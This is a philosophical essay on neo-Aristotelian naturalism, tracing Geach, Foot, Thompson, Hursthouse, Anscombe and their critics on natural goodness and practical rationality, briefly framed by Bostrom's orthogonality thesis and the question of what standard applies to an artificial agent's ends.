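# Natural Goodness and Practical Reason for Artificial Agents: What the Neo-Aristotelian View Says About an AI's Ends

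## How living things are judged good or defective members of their kind

Neo-Aristotelian naturalism is the view in moral philosophy that a living thing is good or defective by the standard of its own species' way of living. On this view, an owl that cannot see in the dark is a defective owl, and human beings are judged good or bad in the same way. The British philosopher Philippa Foot gave the best-known statement of the view in *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she applies it to the reasons people act on. On her account, a person who sees no reason to keep a promise reasons badly as a human being, much as the owl sees badly as an owl. Her student Michael Thompson worked out the view's underlying logic, and both drew on Elizabeth Anscombe, who had sketched a theory of this type decades earlier.

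Philosophers developed this account for plants, animals and people. If a species' way of living is the standard for good reasoning in its members, what is the standard for an artificial agent, which belongs to no species?

The answer bears on Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. If Bostrom is right, a machine could out-think every human being and still have making paperclips as its only final goal, so its makers could not rely on intelligence to give it decent goals. Someone who counts bad goals as a fault in reasoning seems to deny this, but whether she does depends on what standard, if any, applies to the machine.

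### "Good" needs a noun

The theory starts with a point about grammar. In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach distinguishes two kinds of adjective. To say that something is a red book is to say that it is a book and that it is red, and Geach calls adjectives that can be separated from the noun in this way predicative. "Big" cannot be separated like this. If "this is a big flea" meant "this is a flea, and this is big", then a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach calls adjectives like "big" attributive, and he argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive.

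His evidence is an example of two people looking at a distant object. One can see that it is red. The other, who is colour-blind but has sharper eyes, can see that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. Two observers could not learn that it is a good car by combining one's knowledge that it is a car with the other's knowledge that it is good, because nobody can know that the thing is good without knowing what it is.

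Whatever is good is good as a thing of some kind. A good knife is sharp, a good stomach digests what its owner eats, and a good wolf (not Geach's example) hunts well with its pack. Geach argues that this variation does not make "good" ambiguous, and he compares the word to "the square of". No single number turns every number into its square when you multiply by it, yet "the square of" is not ambiguous, and each number determines its own square. In the same way, the noun determines what counts as a good one, whatever the speaker happens to like. A person with no interest in cricket can understand what a good batting wicket is, and calling someone a good burglar is no recommendation.

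Foot made this point with a joke. According to Hacker-Wright's *Philippa Foot's Metaethics*, she would hold up a small bit of paper, ask her audience whether it was good, and then offer to pass it round for a closer look.

Geach thought it much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than from "knife" to "good knife". He believed someone could do it, but he did not try to in that paper. The step is easier for knives because people make them to do a job, whereas nobody set a job for wolves or human beings. Foot needed to show that nouns like "wolf" and "human being" can fix a standard anyway.

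### Natural and secondary goodness

Foot bases her answer on the idea of a life form, the characteristic way of living of a kind of organism, which one has to know to understand the organism's parts and what it does. Natural goodness, in her sense, belongs only to living things, their parts and their activities, and it depends on how the individual relates to its life form. Secondary goodness depends on the interests of something else. An oak's roots are naturally good when they hold the tree up and draw water, because that is how oaks live. The soil around them is good in the secondary sense because it suits the oak, and so is a good house, because it suits the people in it.

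The same organism can do well by one measure and badly by the other. Thompson, in *Apprehending Human Form*, mentions a tree that wins a prize at a bonsai exhibition but is woefully deformed as a Japanese black pine. The judges' standard comes from what people enjoy looking at, not from the tree's own way of living, so they are not making a mistake.

According to Thompson's *The Representation of Life* (1995), a creator's wishes would not change the account of how an animal's parts and habits serve its own life. If God made a furry animal in order to have plenty of pink fur along the banks of the Monongahela, the fur would serve God's purpose, but that account would stay the same. Living things differ in this way from artefacts and techniques, such as a carburettor that mixes air and fuel or a bath of lye that hardens leather. Redwoods were making glucose long before anybody knew it, whereas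 a technique that nobody has ever thought of exists only as a possibility.

A naturally good animal can still be unlucky. Foot imagines the swiftest deer in a herd, which runs ahead of the others and so is the one that falls into the hunter's trap. Its speed makes it a good deer, but also leads to its capture. Some readers conclude that, for Foot, excellence only tends to benefit the animal that has it. Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, thinks the connection is tighter, because he separates having a well-formed capacity from exercising it. The trapped deer may still have excellent legs, but it has lost the chance to run, feed and breed, and nobody could explain why the trap is bad for it without describing how deer live. On this reading, the concepts of harm and benefit presuppose the animal's life form.

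Lott tests the claim on wolves in a zoo. Wolves by nature hunt in packs, yet a zoo wolf gets its meat from a keeper and avoids the dangers of the hunt, so something outside its way of life seems to benefit it. Lott replies that the meat is good for the wolf only because it suits a wolf's digestion, and that being unable to hunt is a real loss even to a well-fed animal. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second is less secure, since a critic could fairly ask what, apart from the theory, shows that a healthy and contented zoo wolf is missing anything.

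Foot's distinction also helps with an objection to Geach. The philosopher Charles Pigden pointed out that people call a nuclear missile bad, or evil, even when they think it is an excellent missile. So there seems to be a way of being bad without being a bad member of a kind. Hacker-Wright grants that Geach's paper contains no obvious reply, and offers two on Foot's behalf. Someone who calls the missile bad may mean that it is bad for people, which is a secondary judgment that anybody benevolent will care about. Or they may mean that there is no good way to use it, so whoever fires it acts badly as a human being. Both replies tie "bad" back to a noun, "human being", and they work as long as that noun sets a standard, which Geach had left open.

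### Thompson's five judgments

Thompson showed how much of this is already present in ordinary descriptions of plants and animals. He distinguishes five forms of judgment, in which S stands for a life form, X for an individual, and F, G and H for what we say about them.

| Type | Thompson's name | General form |
|---|---|---|
| A | Life-form attribution | X is an S |
| B | Natural-history judgment | The S is, has or does F |
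| C | Vital description | This S is, has or does G (or was, or will be) |
| D | Judgment of natural goodness or badness | This S is sound, or defective, as an S, in that it is, has or does H |
| E | Judgment of natural standard | An S is sound, or defective, in a certain respect if it is, has or does G |

Thompson illustrates these judgments with an invented jellyfish. An expert on jellyfish visits a distant reef and finds a tiny specimen with too many mouths, stubby tentacles and a very thin bell (the upper part of the body) that spreads over the rest like an umbrella. She takes it for a deformed cross jelly, a species she knows, and wonders whether chemical pollution is the cause. Then she discovers that the reef is full of them, and so is a second reef many miles to the south, where the same pollution could not have reached. Eventually she comes to see them as a new species rather than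 damaged cross jellies. She names it the umbrella jelly, and can now make a judgment of type A about any one of them, "this is an umbrella jelly".

She can now begin a monograph, written in sentences of type B. The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles. It is an egg, then a polyp (the stage before the adult), then a medusa (the swimming adult). These sentences are natural-history judgments, also known as Aristotelian categoricals, and their present tense does not refer to today. We say that "the umbrella jelly" is an egg and then is a polyp, even though a particular jelly was an egg last month and is a polyp today. Each sentence helps to explain others, as the shape of the bell helps to explain how the animal swims. Thompson calls the complete set of true ones the natural history of the kind.

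The monograph in turn lets her say more about the individual in front of her, in judgments of type C. She can say whether this jelly is swimming upwards or being carried by a current, and whether its bell is contracting in order to swim or in reaction to a predator, which she could not tell from the movement alone. She can even correctly identify the reproductive organs of an animal that has never bred and that she is about to dissect. Those parts are connected with reproduction through the animal's kind, not through anything in its own history.

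Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, makes the same point with cell division, which is reproduction in a bacterium but growth or repair in a condor. The process looks much the same under a microscope, and only the life form determines what it amounts to. In *The Representation of Life*, he considers a physical duplicate of a living man, assembled by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Philosophers had already doubted whether such a creature could have thoughts. Thompson puts so much weight on the kind that he denies the creature has ears or a brain, or is alive at all, since it has no kind by which to judge whether the things at its sides are weak arms or mutilated wings. He half suspects that no one can sensibly imagine the case, and many readers will feel that something that breathes and bleeds is alive however it came to exist.

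Judgments of defect begin with type D. Once the expert has numbered and named all 144 tentacles, she can say that one jelly is missing a tentacle and that another has a mouth that does not work. She can also correct her first impression of the animal that started the inquiry, though the animal itself has not changed. It would have been badly deformed if it had been a cross jelly, but it was quite sound as an umbrella jelly, apart perhaps from a few broken tentacles. Type E then states the standard in general terms, so that an umbrella jelly is defective in its tentacles if it has fewer than 144. Thompson describes these general standards as the natural history transposed "into an evaluative key".

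Thompson and Foot place moral criticism on the same chart. "That was unjust of him" is a type D judgment about a human being's will, just as "he is blind" is one about his eyes. In the interview *Philippa Foot*, Lewis asked Foot for the main idea of her book. She referred to Thompson's summary, that vice is a form of natural defect, and said, "That's exactly what I believe".

### Why natural history is not statistics

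Thompson thinks "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles" is not a rough report of what most umbrella jellies have, and the example of their eggs shows why. The monograph will say that the mature umbrella jelly lays hundreds of eggs. Suppose it lays 300. If the population is stable, each adult leaves on average one adult behind it, so one egg in 300, or about 0.33%, grows up. "The egg becomes a polyp and then a medusa" is therefore false of more than 99% of the eggs there have ever been. If even half of them grew up, each generation would be 150 times as large as the one before, and a single jelly would have 3,375,000 descendants in the third generation. Thompson says the seas would soon clog. The same reasoning would apply if the jelly laid tens of millions of eggs.

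Yet the sentence belongs in the monograph. A monograph that instead recorded what usually happens to the eggs would describe how umbrella jellies get eaten, but not where they come from. Readers could not even tell from it why laying eggs counts as reproduction.

*The Representation of Life* considers and rejects other ways of restating such sentences in more familiar terms. They can't be about "all" members of a kind, because human beings shed their milk teeth, though some people keep a few. They can't be about "most" members either, because the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, though most mayflies die long before breeding. Adding "under normal conditions" or "if nothing interferes" is circular, because deciding what counts as interference depends on sentences of the same kind. A bobcat cub will die if left to itself and grow if its mother nurses it, yet nobody considers the nursing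 interference, because bobcats nurse their young, and that is itself a fact of natural history. Restricting the sentences to "properly constituted" bobcats doesn't help, since one would then have to say what a properly constituted bobcat is.

Natural-history judgments also combine differently from statistics. "The S is F" and "the S is G" together imply that the S is both F and G. But if 60% of a population is F and 60% is G, the share that is both could be as low as 20%. Thompson comments that "nobody's perfect", since natural-history judgments can be added together indefinitely, until the combined description is true of no individual that has ever lived.

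The sentences do support a verdict on individuals. Thompson's rule is that if the S is F and this S is not F, then this S is defective in that it is not F. His rule for oddness is that if most A's are F and this A is not F, then this A is odd in that it is not F. If someone asks what the others have to do with this one, Thompson says the answer is "Not much, really" in the case of oddness. In the case of defect it is "Everything", because we had to refer to the kind to say what this individual was in the first place.

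"The egg becomes a medusa" is part of the natural history, so the rule, read literally, would make 299 of every 300 eggs defective, including healthy ones that a fish happened to swallow. Thompson himself calls the rule "simple-minded". Lott's distinction between a capacity and its exercise suggests a way to fix it. The swallowed egg had the capacity to grow, but the fish stopped it, as the trap did with the deer, so the egg was not defective even though its life went badly.

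### Which facts about a kind count

Foot also holds that not every departure from a species' usual pattern is a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) illustrates this with her example of the blue tit, which usually has a patch of blue on its head. The patch plays no role in the bird's life, so Foot says that a blue tit without one is not defective, so long as it can carry on its life without hindrance. The peacock's tail is different because the male displays it to attract a mate, so a peacock with a drab tail lacks something that peacocks need.

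Foot says fairly exactly what kind of job this has to be for plants and animals. According to Levy (2009), Foot's derivation begins with a life cycle that consists, roughly, of self-maintenance and reproduction. Natural-history sentences then describe how a particular species manages these things, such as "deer run swiftly", which is how deer get away from predators. The norms come from those sentences, and an individual is sound or defective according to whether it meets them. Slowness is therefore a defect in a deer but not in a tortoise, because tortoises do not live by running.

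The same test applies to trees. In general, a tree's leaves rustle in the wind and its roots grow down into the soil. The roots feed the tree and keep it upright, so a tree with shallow, stunted roots is to that extent a bad specimen. The rustling does nothing for the tree, so there would be nothing wrong with a tree whose leaves were silent but still caught the light.

A part's "job" here is what it does in the life of its kind, and it doesn't depend on anyone's intention. Suppose a student dissecting a living frog asks why its heart is contracting. The answer in *The Representation of Life* is that it circulates the blood, and the answer would be the same at the next bench, because the question is about frogs in general and not this frog's history. An intended purpose can go unfulfilled, as when a man goes to the station to catch a train and misses it. But if a kind of plant has blossoms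 of a certain type in order that insects should spread its pollen, then plants of that kind do have those blossoms and insects do spread their pollen. Thompson adds that these claims are not about the past, and so not about natural selection, though some philosophers of biology reject this separation of function from evolutionary history.

Foot does not apply the test unchanged to human beings. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she writes that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be a defective choice, because human good differs from the good of a plant or an animal.

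## Practical rationality as part of human natural goodness

Foot judges a choice differently from an incapacity because human beings live by choosing for reasons. A hungry dog takes the meat off the table, but a hungry person can want it and still leave it alone because it is somebody else's dinner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot says that other animals go for the good things they see, while human beings "go for what they see as good". If acting on reasons is part of human life in the way that hunting in packs is part of a wolf's, then people can do it well or badly. Practical rationality is excellence in recognising reasons and acting on them, including reasons about which ends to have.

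Foot did not think this step needed a new sense of "good". In Voorhoeve's *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), an interview from 2002, she moves from the roots of trees to the night vision of owls and then to the human will. She remarks that animals that liked alcohol and had enough of it would probably drink themselves to death, but people can find out what drink does to them and resist it. So people need temperance, much as deer need speed. Lacking temperance is a defect of the will, and so is failing to look after oneself. Foot disliked the word "moral" for such judgments because it suggests that only concern for others counts.

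### From good roots to good reasons

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A living thing's parts and activities are good or defective according to what its life form requires.
2. Human beings characteristically live by recognising reasons and acting on them.
3. What human life requires determines what counts as a good reason for a human being, and no separate standard, such as the satisfaction of desire, does so.
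4. Human life requires people to count certain facts as reasons, for instance that they have made a promise, that a child is hungry, or that smoking will kill them.
5. So a person who gives these facts no weight is reasoning badly as a human being.

In an interview with Baggini in *The Natural*, Foot defines practical rationality as "taking the right things as reasons". The examples of the child and the cigarettes are her own, from the same interview.

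The argument depends on premise 3. Without it, the other premises show at most that someone who ignores his promises has a defective will. Many people would say that about a successful swindler and still insist that there is nothing wrong with his reasoning. Premise 3 rules out having a defective will but sound practical reasoning. The swindler may be very good at finding means to his ends, but that is only part of reasoning well about what to do, and he is bad at the rest.

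In *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, Hlobil and Nieswandt distinguish the question of what you should do from the question of why something counts as a reason to do it. Suppose a friend helped you to get a job, and that this is a conclusive reason to thank her. Her help then settles whether you should thank her, and you need no further reason. Foot appeals to the human life form to explain why her help counts as a reason at all. You can thank your friend for the right reason without having any view about human nature, just as you can draw a valid inference without being able to prove that it is valid. Some critics misread the premise as an instruction to aim at being a good specimen of humanity. They ask why anybody should care about that, since land mines can be defective as land mines and we may be glad of it. Hlobil and Nieswandt think these critics have run the two questions together.

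So Foot does not have to give a reason to be a good human being, since her argument does not say that people must want to be one. This reply does not show that premise 3 is true, but it makes clear that she has to defend a claim about what makes something a reason, a claim she thought was false for most of her career.

### Foot's change of mind

In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Foot assumed that everyone has reason to act in their own interest, and tried to show that the virtues always serve that interest. She compared them to healthy limbs. Whatever you want, you will probably need your hands to get it, and since you live among people who can help or hinder you, you will need justice too. The difficult case was what she called the "tight corner", in which a person may lose everything by being just and would gain by being unjust. She answered by considering the value of a just disposition over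 a whole life rather than the consequences of one act, but she later thought this answer was inadequate.

By 1972 Philippa Foot had given up the claim that morality and self-interest coincide. "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" argues that moral requirements give reasons only to people who have certain desires, such as a desire to help others. She compared morality to etiquette. The rules of etiquette apply to a rude guest whether he likes them or not, but they give him no reason to act if he doesn't care about being polite. She wrote that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia).

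*In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, a paper Foot wrote in the same period, applies this to ends themselves. She wrote that she had never found anyone who could explain the "ought" in "one ought to be moral". If it means "morally ought", the sentence is a tautology; otherwise, it must tie morality to another system, such as prudence or etiquette. She concluded that it makes sense to say an uncaring man ought to care about relieving suffering only if one is already speaking from the moral point of view. She did not think this was a disaster for morality, because some people want to help others more than they want anything else, and she thought such a person could have every virtue while reasoning only from his own desires.

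Both positions start with an idea of rationality based on interest or desire, and then judge moral action by it. Foot's last published paper, *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), applies this test to a real case. In February 1944, a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents that he and a friend had been sentenced to death for refusing to join the SS. He said they would both rather die than "stain our consciences with such deeds of horror".

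A theory of rationality based on present desires gives poor support for calling his refusal rational. He presumably wanted to live and was afraid of hanging, and if choosing to refuse were enough to make the refusal rational, every choice would be rational. A theory based on self-interest does little better. One can count the remorse he would have felt in the SS, but Foot sees special pleading in any attempt to show that hanging was better for him. She admits that she had wrestled with this problem unsuccessfully all her philosophical life.

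Her friend Warren Quinn changed her mind by asking why practical rationality would be so important if it could be rational to do despicable things. People treat it as a kind of master virtue, and in *Rationality and the Human Good* Quinn describes even the neo-Humean version as "the most authoritative practical excellence". Neo-Humean theories, named after David Hume, base reasons on what the agent wants. But if rationality is only the efficient pursuit of whatever one wants, a man with cruel desires is rationally required to be efficiently cruel. It is hard to see what authority such rationality could have over anybody's life.

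Quinn concluded that there was something wrong with the theory. Foot took this to reverse the usual order, in which morality had to pass the test of rationality. On her later view, goodness of will is a condition on what may count as practical rationality, so if a theory makes the farm boy's refusal look dubious, the theory is at fault. Quinn had criticized only theories that base rationality on desire or self-interest, but Foot saw that the same test would apply to any theory of rationality.

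She allowed that reasons of self-interest, desire, family and friendship can sometimes outweigh moral considerations. A soldier in enemy hands may lie to save himself, and someone may break a trivial promise for an unexpected chance to do something they have wanted to do for years. But she claimed that no correct theory of rationality would recommend an act that is shameful, all things considered.

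Quinn's question supports only part of premise 3. It gives a reason to reject a separate, morally neutral standard, but does not show that the needs of human life supply the right one. A neo-Humean can resist even the case against a neutral standard. Voorhoeve suggests to Foot that consistently pursuing what a person cares about obviously matters to that person, since the ends are hers. A neo-Humean who agrees could treat practical rationality as something like a good memory, useful to its owner but admirable only when the owner's ends are. They would then have to accept that calling an act irrational no longer settles what anyone should do. Quinn's argument is therefore powerful against philosophers who want rationality to be both morally neutral and supreme, but much weaker against those who will give up its supremacy.

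### Why people need promises

Foot has to argue for premise 4 one kind of reason at a time, and her side has worked out the case of promising best. The account of promising comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who never set it out in one place. *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity* (Nieswandt 2016) pieces it together from several of her papers.

Anscombe begins with a puzzle she found in Hume. If you promise to do something, you must do it or be guilty of an offence, and the offence is breaking a promise. To show how little this explains, she invents the word "blip". When you blip a prediction about what you will do, failing to make it come true becomes an offence, and the offence is going against a blip. Nobody could learn from this what blipping is or why it should bind anyone. The same goes for promising, where people seem to create an obligation just by giving a sign that they are doing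 so.

Anscombe's solution separates the moves people make within a practice from the need for the practice. A child learning chess is told "you have to move your king" and learns what a rule is, what a game is and what "have to" means all at once. No further fact behind the rule forces the king to move. Children learn to keep promises in a similar way. But one can also ask why human beings should have the practice at all, and Anscombe answers that everybody constantly needs others to do things for them. Few people have authority over everyone whose help they need, few can threaten or reward others without damage to themselves, and few inspire enough affection to rely on it alone. Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain if they helped each other, but whoever helps first needs some assurance that the other will help in return.

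Promising lets people bind one another without force. Anscombe takes from Aristotle the idea that something is necessary, in one sense, if some good cannot be attained without it. Foot later named this Aristotelian necessity. Promising is necessary to human beings in this sense.

The usefulness of promising does not immediately imply that a particular person must keep a particular promise, especially if nobody would find out that he had broken it. Nieswandt reads Anscombe as refusing to justify single acts by the usefulness of the practice. On this reading, the reason you may not sit in someone's seat is that she bought the ticket, not that private property benefits society. Those benefits matter only indirectly, because the practice could not give her a right to the seat if it served no good. Likewise, the whole reason to keep a promise is that you made it.

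Foot's theory adds that promising works only if people are disposed to treat "I promised" as a reason to act, even when it is inconvenient. Someone without this disposition lacks something human beings need, and by premise 3 that makes him a bad reasoner as well as an unreliable neighbour. He is defective even if promising survives many cheats, just as a wolf that never joins the hunt is defective even if the pack can feed it.

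Others deny that any such argument can start from facts alone. Moral Apologetics' summary of John Hare's *God's Command* includes the objection that a speaker who moves from "he promised" to "he must" has already accepted the rule of promising, and so has not deduced an obligation from a fact. Anscombe could agree about inferences made within the practice of promising. But her argument for having the practice starts from what people cannot get done without it, and it depends on the assumption that these things are worth getting done.

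### Hursthouse's four ends

Rosalind Hursthouse, a former student of Foot's, offers a more general test based on four ends in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). The first two, individual survival and the continuance of the species, match the self-maintenance and reproduction by which Foot judges plants. Hursthouse adds a third for animals that can feel, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and a fourth for social animals, the good functioning of the group. A bee that stings an intruder dies, but it acts as a good bee because it protects the hive.

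Human beings are social animals, so Hursthouse asks whether a character trait tends to serve these four ends. Courage helps people defend themselves and their children. Honesty and generosity help groups function and make possible much of what people enjoy about living together.

The comparison with other animals then runs into a difficulty, because humans have no single way of getting food, as wolves do. People farm, fish, trade or write software. Nor can a human justify what he does by pointing to what others do. A male polar bear that takes no part in raising his cubs is not defective, because that is how polar bears live. But a human father cannot excuse himself by saying that many fathers leave, since he can ask whether he has good reason to. Hursthouse answers that humans do have a characteristic way of living, a rational one, in which they act in ways they can rightly see as good,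 or as things they have reason to do.

The word "rightly" matters a great deal because a sincere volunteer for the SS also sees his conduct as good. But if the four ends determine what is right, human good seems closer to the good of wolves than Foot would allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she thought justice may even require people to give up their lives. The farm boy's refusal did nothing for his survival. Hursthouse can say that people need courage and justice in general, even though these virtues led to the farm boy's death, but then the four ends support his character more directly than they support his choice.

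The ends can also conflict. According to a Moral Apologetics piece on "Good Roots and Good Wolves", Hare's main criticism of both philosophers is that they treat human nature as too unified. Fierce loyalty may make a group function well while its members treat outsiders cruelly. Hursthouse can reply that people cannot rightly see such cruelty as good. That may be so, but her reply then relies on a judgment about reasons that the four ends have not supplied.

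### Virtues as perfected powers

Hacker-Wright (2020), in *Virtues as Perfections of Human Powers*, gives the theory a different foundation. He complains that many readers think Foot bases ethics on the empirical study of human nature, although she says the human good is of its own kind. These readers wonder how else her view could count as naturalism. He answers with Aristotelian essentialism, the doctrine that things have real natures, which explain what they can do. Human nature includes the powers of reason, will and desire, and on his account the virtues are those powers perfected.

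People exercise these powers in properly human action, when they pursue something they understand as good. Absent-mindedly scratching one's beard is not action of this kind. Thomas Aquinas, on whom Hacker-Wright draws, matched virtues to powers. Practical wisdom perfects reason as it bears on action, justice perfects the will, and courage and temperance put fear and appetite in order. On this view, a coward may know what he should do, but his disordered fear prevents him from doing it.

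This version explains how a bad end could be a failure of reason. If practical reason is a power to grasp what is good, someone who sees nothing good in keeping a promise has failed to grasp something that this power exists to grasp. The account also doesn't require showing that each virtue helps people survive or have children. But it depends on a metaphysics of natures and powers that many philosophers reject, and even those who accept it may ask why justice, rather than cunning, is the perfected state of the will. Foot would answer by appealing to what human beings need, which brings the argument back to cases like promising.

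### Which final goals are defective in a human being

Some final goals are bad whatever else a person pursues. In the Voorhoeve interview, Foot gives the example of Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children and took pleasure in it. She says that somebody who helped the Wests go on enjoying themselves would surely not have benefited them. She infers that when we call happiness the human good, we mean the enjoyment of good things, the objects of an innocent will. Lott quotes her phrase for this, "enjoyment in attaining, and in pursuing, right ends". The example may not fully support her inference, since our horror at the Wests could be what stops us from using the word "benefit".

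Other goals are harmless until somebody puts them above everything else. Foot considers someone who thinks being fashionable is the most important thing in life. Such a person isn't wicked, but Foot thinks we understand what someone means when he says on his deathbed that he wasted his life on things that didn't matter. Earlier she had said much the same about spending one's life pursuing wealth or fame at the expense of good relationships. Voorhoeve objects that this sounds like preaching. "It is preaching!" she replies, and adds that there is good preaching and bad.

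A person can also be defective because of the goals he lacks, if he cares nothing for other people or his own future. Beyond that, the view allows people to have different goals. Foot tells Baggini that some people care about art and some don't, and she sees no problem with that. On her premises, someone could even collect paperclips for the love of it without being defective. But a person whose only final goal was making paperclips would be defective, because he would care about a promise, a hungry child or his own failing health only when it affected the supply of paperclips.

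### The Humean reply

A Humean will say that this paperclip-maker is very odd, and perhaps dangerous, but has made no mistake of reason. Humeans do allow for some mistakes. A thirsty man has no reason to drink from a poisoned well, even if he thinks the water is clean, because drinking would not get him what he wants. But someone who has all the facts right, chooses effective means and doesn't care about promises or other people's suffering can agree that he is a defective human being and carry on as before.

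In her earlier work, Foot called this man the "cool calculating man", and Voorhoeve asks her what good it does to call him irrational. She concedes that "irrational" may not be quite the right word, but says he is still defective because he fails to recognise and act on a reason. She also doesn't have to find words that would move him. Hlobil and Nieswandt point out that people sometimes act irrationally while knowing that they are, so a correct account of reasons may well leave some of its readers unmoved.

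Foot then turns to a young smoker who says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve first replies that it depends on whether his attitudes are consistent. So Foot supposes that the smoker cares about being well dressed at forty but not about being healthy then. Voorhoeve now wants to say that the smoker is missing something he should recognise, and Foot asks where that "should" comes from. Voorhoeve suggests that it is normal to care about one's health, then withdraws the suggestion and admits he is conflicted.

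Most people think the smoker is being silly, even though he is not frustrating any desire he now has. If they count this as a fault in his practical reasoning, they have accepted that reasons can exist without a matching desire. Foot challenges them to find a basis for practical rationality that includes prudence but leaves out justice and charity. Her own basis includes all three, because human beings need to look ahead, keep faith with one another and care for those who need help. It also includes ordinary efficiency, because they need to take effective means to their ends.

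The challenge works well against anyone who holds that self-interest gives everybody reasons and morality does not, which was Foot's own position in 1972. It works less well against a strict Humean. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater good, so a Humean can say that the smoker is foolish and will regret smoking, but that his reasoning contains no error. Foot would keep the ordinary verdict that the smoker is foolish and shape her theory of reasons to fit it, while the Humean doubts that this verdict is about reasoning at all.

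Even so, the Humean needs to explain why it is a fault to neglect the means to one's own ends. If the explanation is that nobody could get far in life otherwise, it is the same sort that Foot gives for prudence and promising. A Humean might say instead that wanting an end partly consists in being disposed to take the means to it, so the explanation doesn't depend on facts about human needs. The two sides could then agree that the cool calculating man is a bad human being but still disagree about whether there is any reason he has failed to see.

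## Whether facts about a life form can ground reasons even for humans

Humeans doubt that practical reason has any standard beyond taking effective means to one's ends. Other critics accept a further standard but deny that facts about the human species could supply it. Neo-Aristotelians developed their account of reasons with human beings in mind, so if these critics are right, nobody should expect it to settle what ends an artificial agent ought to have.

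### The evolutionary objection

On a common view in the philosophy of biology, a trait's function is the effect that caused it to spread among an organism's ancestors. William FitzPatrick and others object that such functions serve the spread of genes, which may do the organism no good and others great harm. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill its cubs. The mothers then come into heat sooner and bear the new males' young. If natural goodness follows function in this sense, a male lion that spares the cubs is defective. Natural selection shaped human beings too, and may have favoured aggression towards strangers, or killing infants when food was short.

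In *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, Moosavi describes a dilemma that critics such as Elijah Millgram and Chrisoula Andreou have raised for Foot. If she takes her idea of human nature from evolutionary biology, the good traits will be those that promote survival and reproduction, and these won't match the virtues. If she takes it from somewhere else, she can keep the virtues but can't justifiably call her theory naturalistic.

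Foot begins her answer by distinguishing a feature's function from its evolutionary history. *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons* (Hendley 2009) quotes a passage in which she explains that when biologists call a feature an adaptation, they are talking about how the species came to have it. A feature's function, in her sense, is the part it plays in the lives of individuals at a certain time. William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two hundred years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and nothing in Darwin proved him wrong. So we can ask what generosity does in human life without asking whose genes it once helped to spread.

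This deals with the genes but not the lions. Male lions still kill cubs as part of how they reproduce, so by Foot's own test for animals, cub-killing is good in a lion, whatever happened in the past. Foot could grant this, since nobody blames a lion, but she would then need to explain why killing his stepchildren isn't also good in a man.

Her explanation is that human flourishing involves more than surviving and having children. It includes recognising reasons and acting on them, and Hacker-Wright and Lott add that people understand this side of their lives partly by interpreting themselves, which biologists cannot do for them. So a discovery about ancestral genes could not show that infanticide is good human conduct. Hendley gives biologists a bigger role, since he thinks studies of how altruism evolved can be evidence that it has a function in human life now. But studies of how aggression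 evolved could likewise be evidence that aggression has a function, and we cannot learn from biology alone which of the two to encourage.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theory is still naturalistic. Lott thinks it never took a side on whether moral facts are natural facts in the sense that matters in metaethics. Moosavi thinks this concedes too much, because nobody doubts that facts about oak trees are natural, including the fact that deep roots are good in an oak. If moral goodness is the same kind of goodness in another living thing, it is natural too, even if scientists cannot discover it by their usual methods.

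This is a fair defence of the word "natural", but it is in tension with the reply about infanticide. That reply depended on how much human good differs from a lion's, while Moosavi's argument depends on how alike they are. Neo-Aristotelians can hold both views if judgments about humans and lions are alike only in form, in that each compares an individual with what its kind requires, and those requirements differ. But then we cannot use the comparison with oaks and lions to work out what human beings require.

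### McDowell's rational wolf

Even a correct list of human requirements might not give anyone a reason to act. John McDowell raised this problem in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), six years before Foot's book came out, by imagining a wolf that acquires the power to reason. An ordinary wolf joins the hunt, but the rational wolf can think of alternatives, such as hanging back while the others do the dangerous work and then taking a share of the meat. It can know that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why it should join them.

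McDowell concludes that facts about wolves no longer settle whether the wolf should cheat. Once the wolf can reason, he writes, "the nature of the species abdicates from a previously unquestionable authority" over what the individual does. Human beings are in the same position. A man who learns that people need justice can still ask whether he has reason to be just, and calling him defective won't help if he doesn't see why such defects matter. In a similar criticism of Foot, Levy concludes that natural goodness may be a real sort of goodness but is not an adequate foundation for practical rationality.

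Hlobil and Nieswandt answer by distinguishing a reason to act from an explanation of why it counts as a reason. The wolf may want a further reason to hunt. But if no reason counts until there is another one behind it, the new reason will need one too, and so on without end. Or the wolf may want to know why the pack's need is a reason at all. This is a theoretical question, and any true explanation can answer it, including one about wolves. The wolf can join the hunt before it has the answer, just as people can draw an inference before they have a proof that it is valid.

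Hlobil and Nieswandt think it would be misleading for a critic to compare human nature to the rules of duelling, an example of Foot's. Those rules may give a man a reason to fire back when his opponent has fired, but he can still reject duelling as foolish because he has other reasons to set against the rules. If the human life form sets the standard for all his reasons, he has none left with which to judge that standard. Nor can he choose what to treat as a good reason in the way he can choose to fight a duel. If somebody paid him to take a pill that made him treat insults as reasons to shoot, the money would be a reason to take the pill, but an insult still wouldn't be a reason to shoot.

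This does not refute McDowell, and Hlobil and Nieswandt concede that one part of the dispute ends in stalemate. If McDowell's defenders say that reason has a standard independent of the human life form, they assume what Foot denies. But Foot's defenders rely on the claim that the life form sets the standard, and the wolf's question is a way of doubting that claim.

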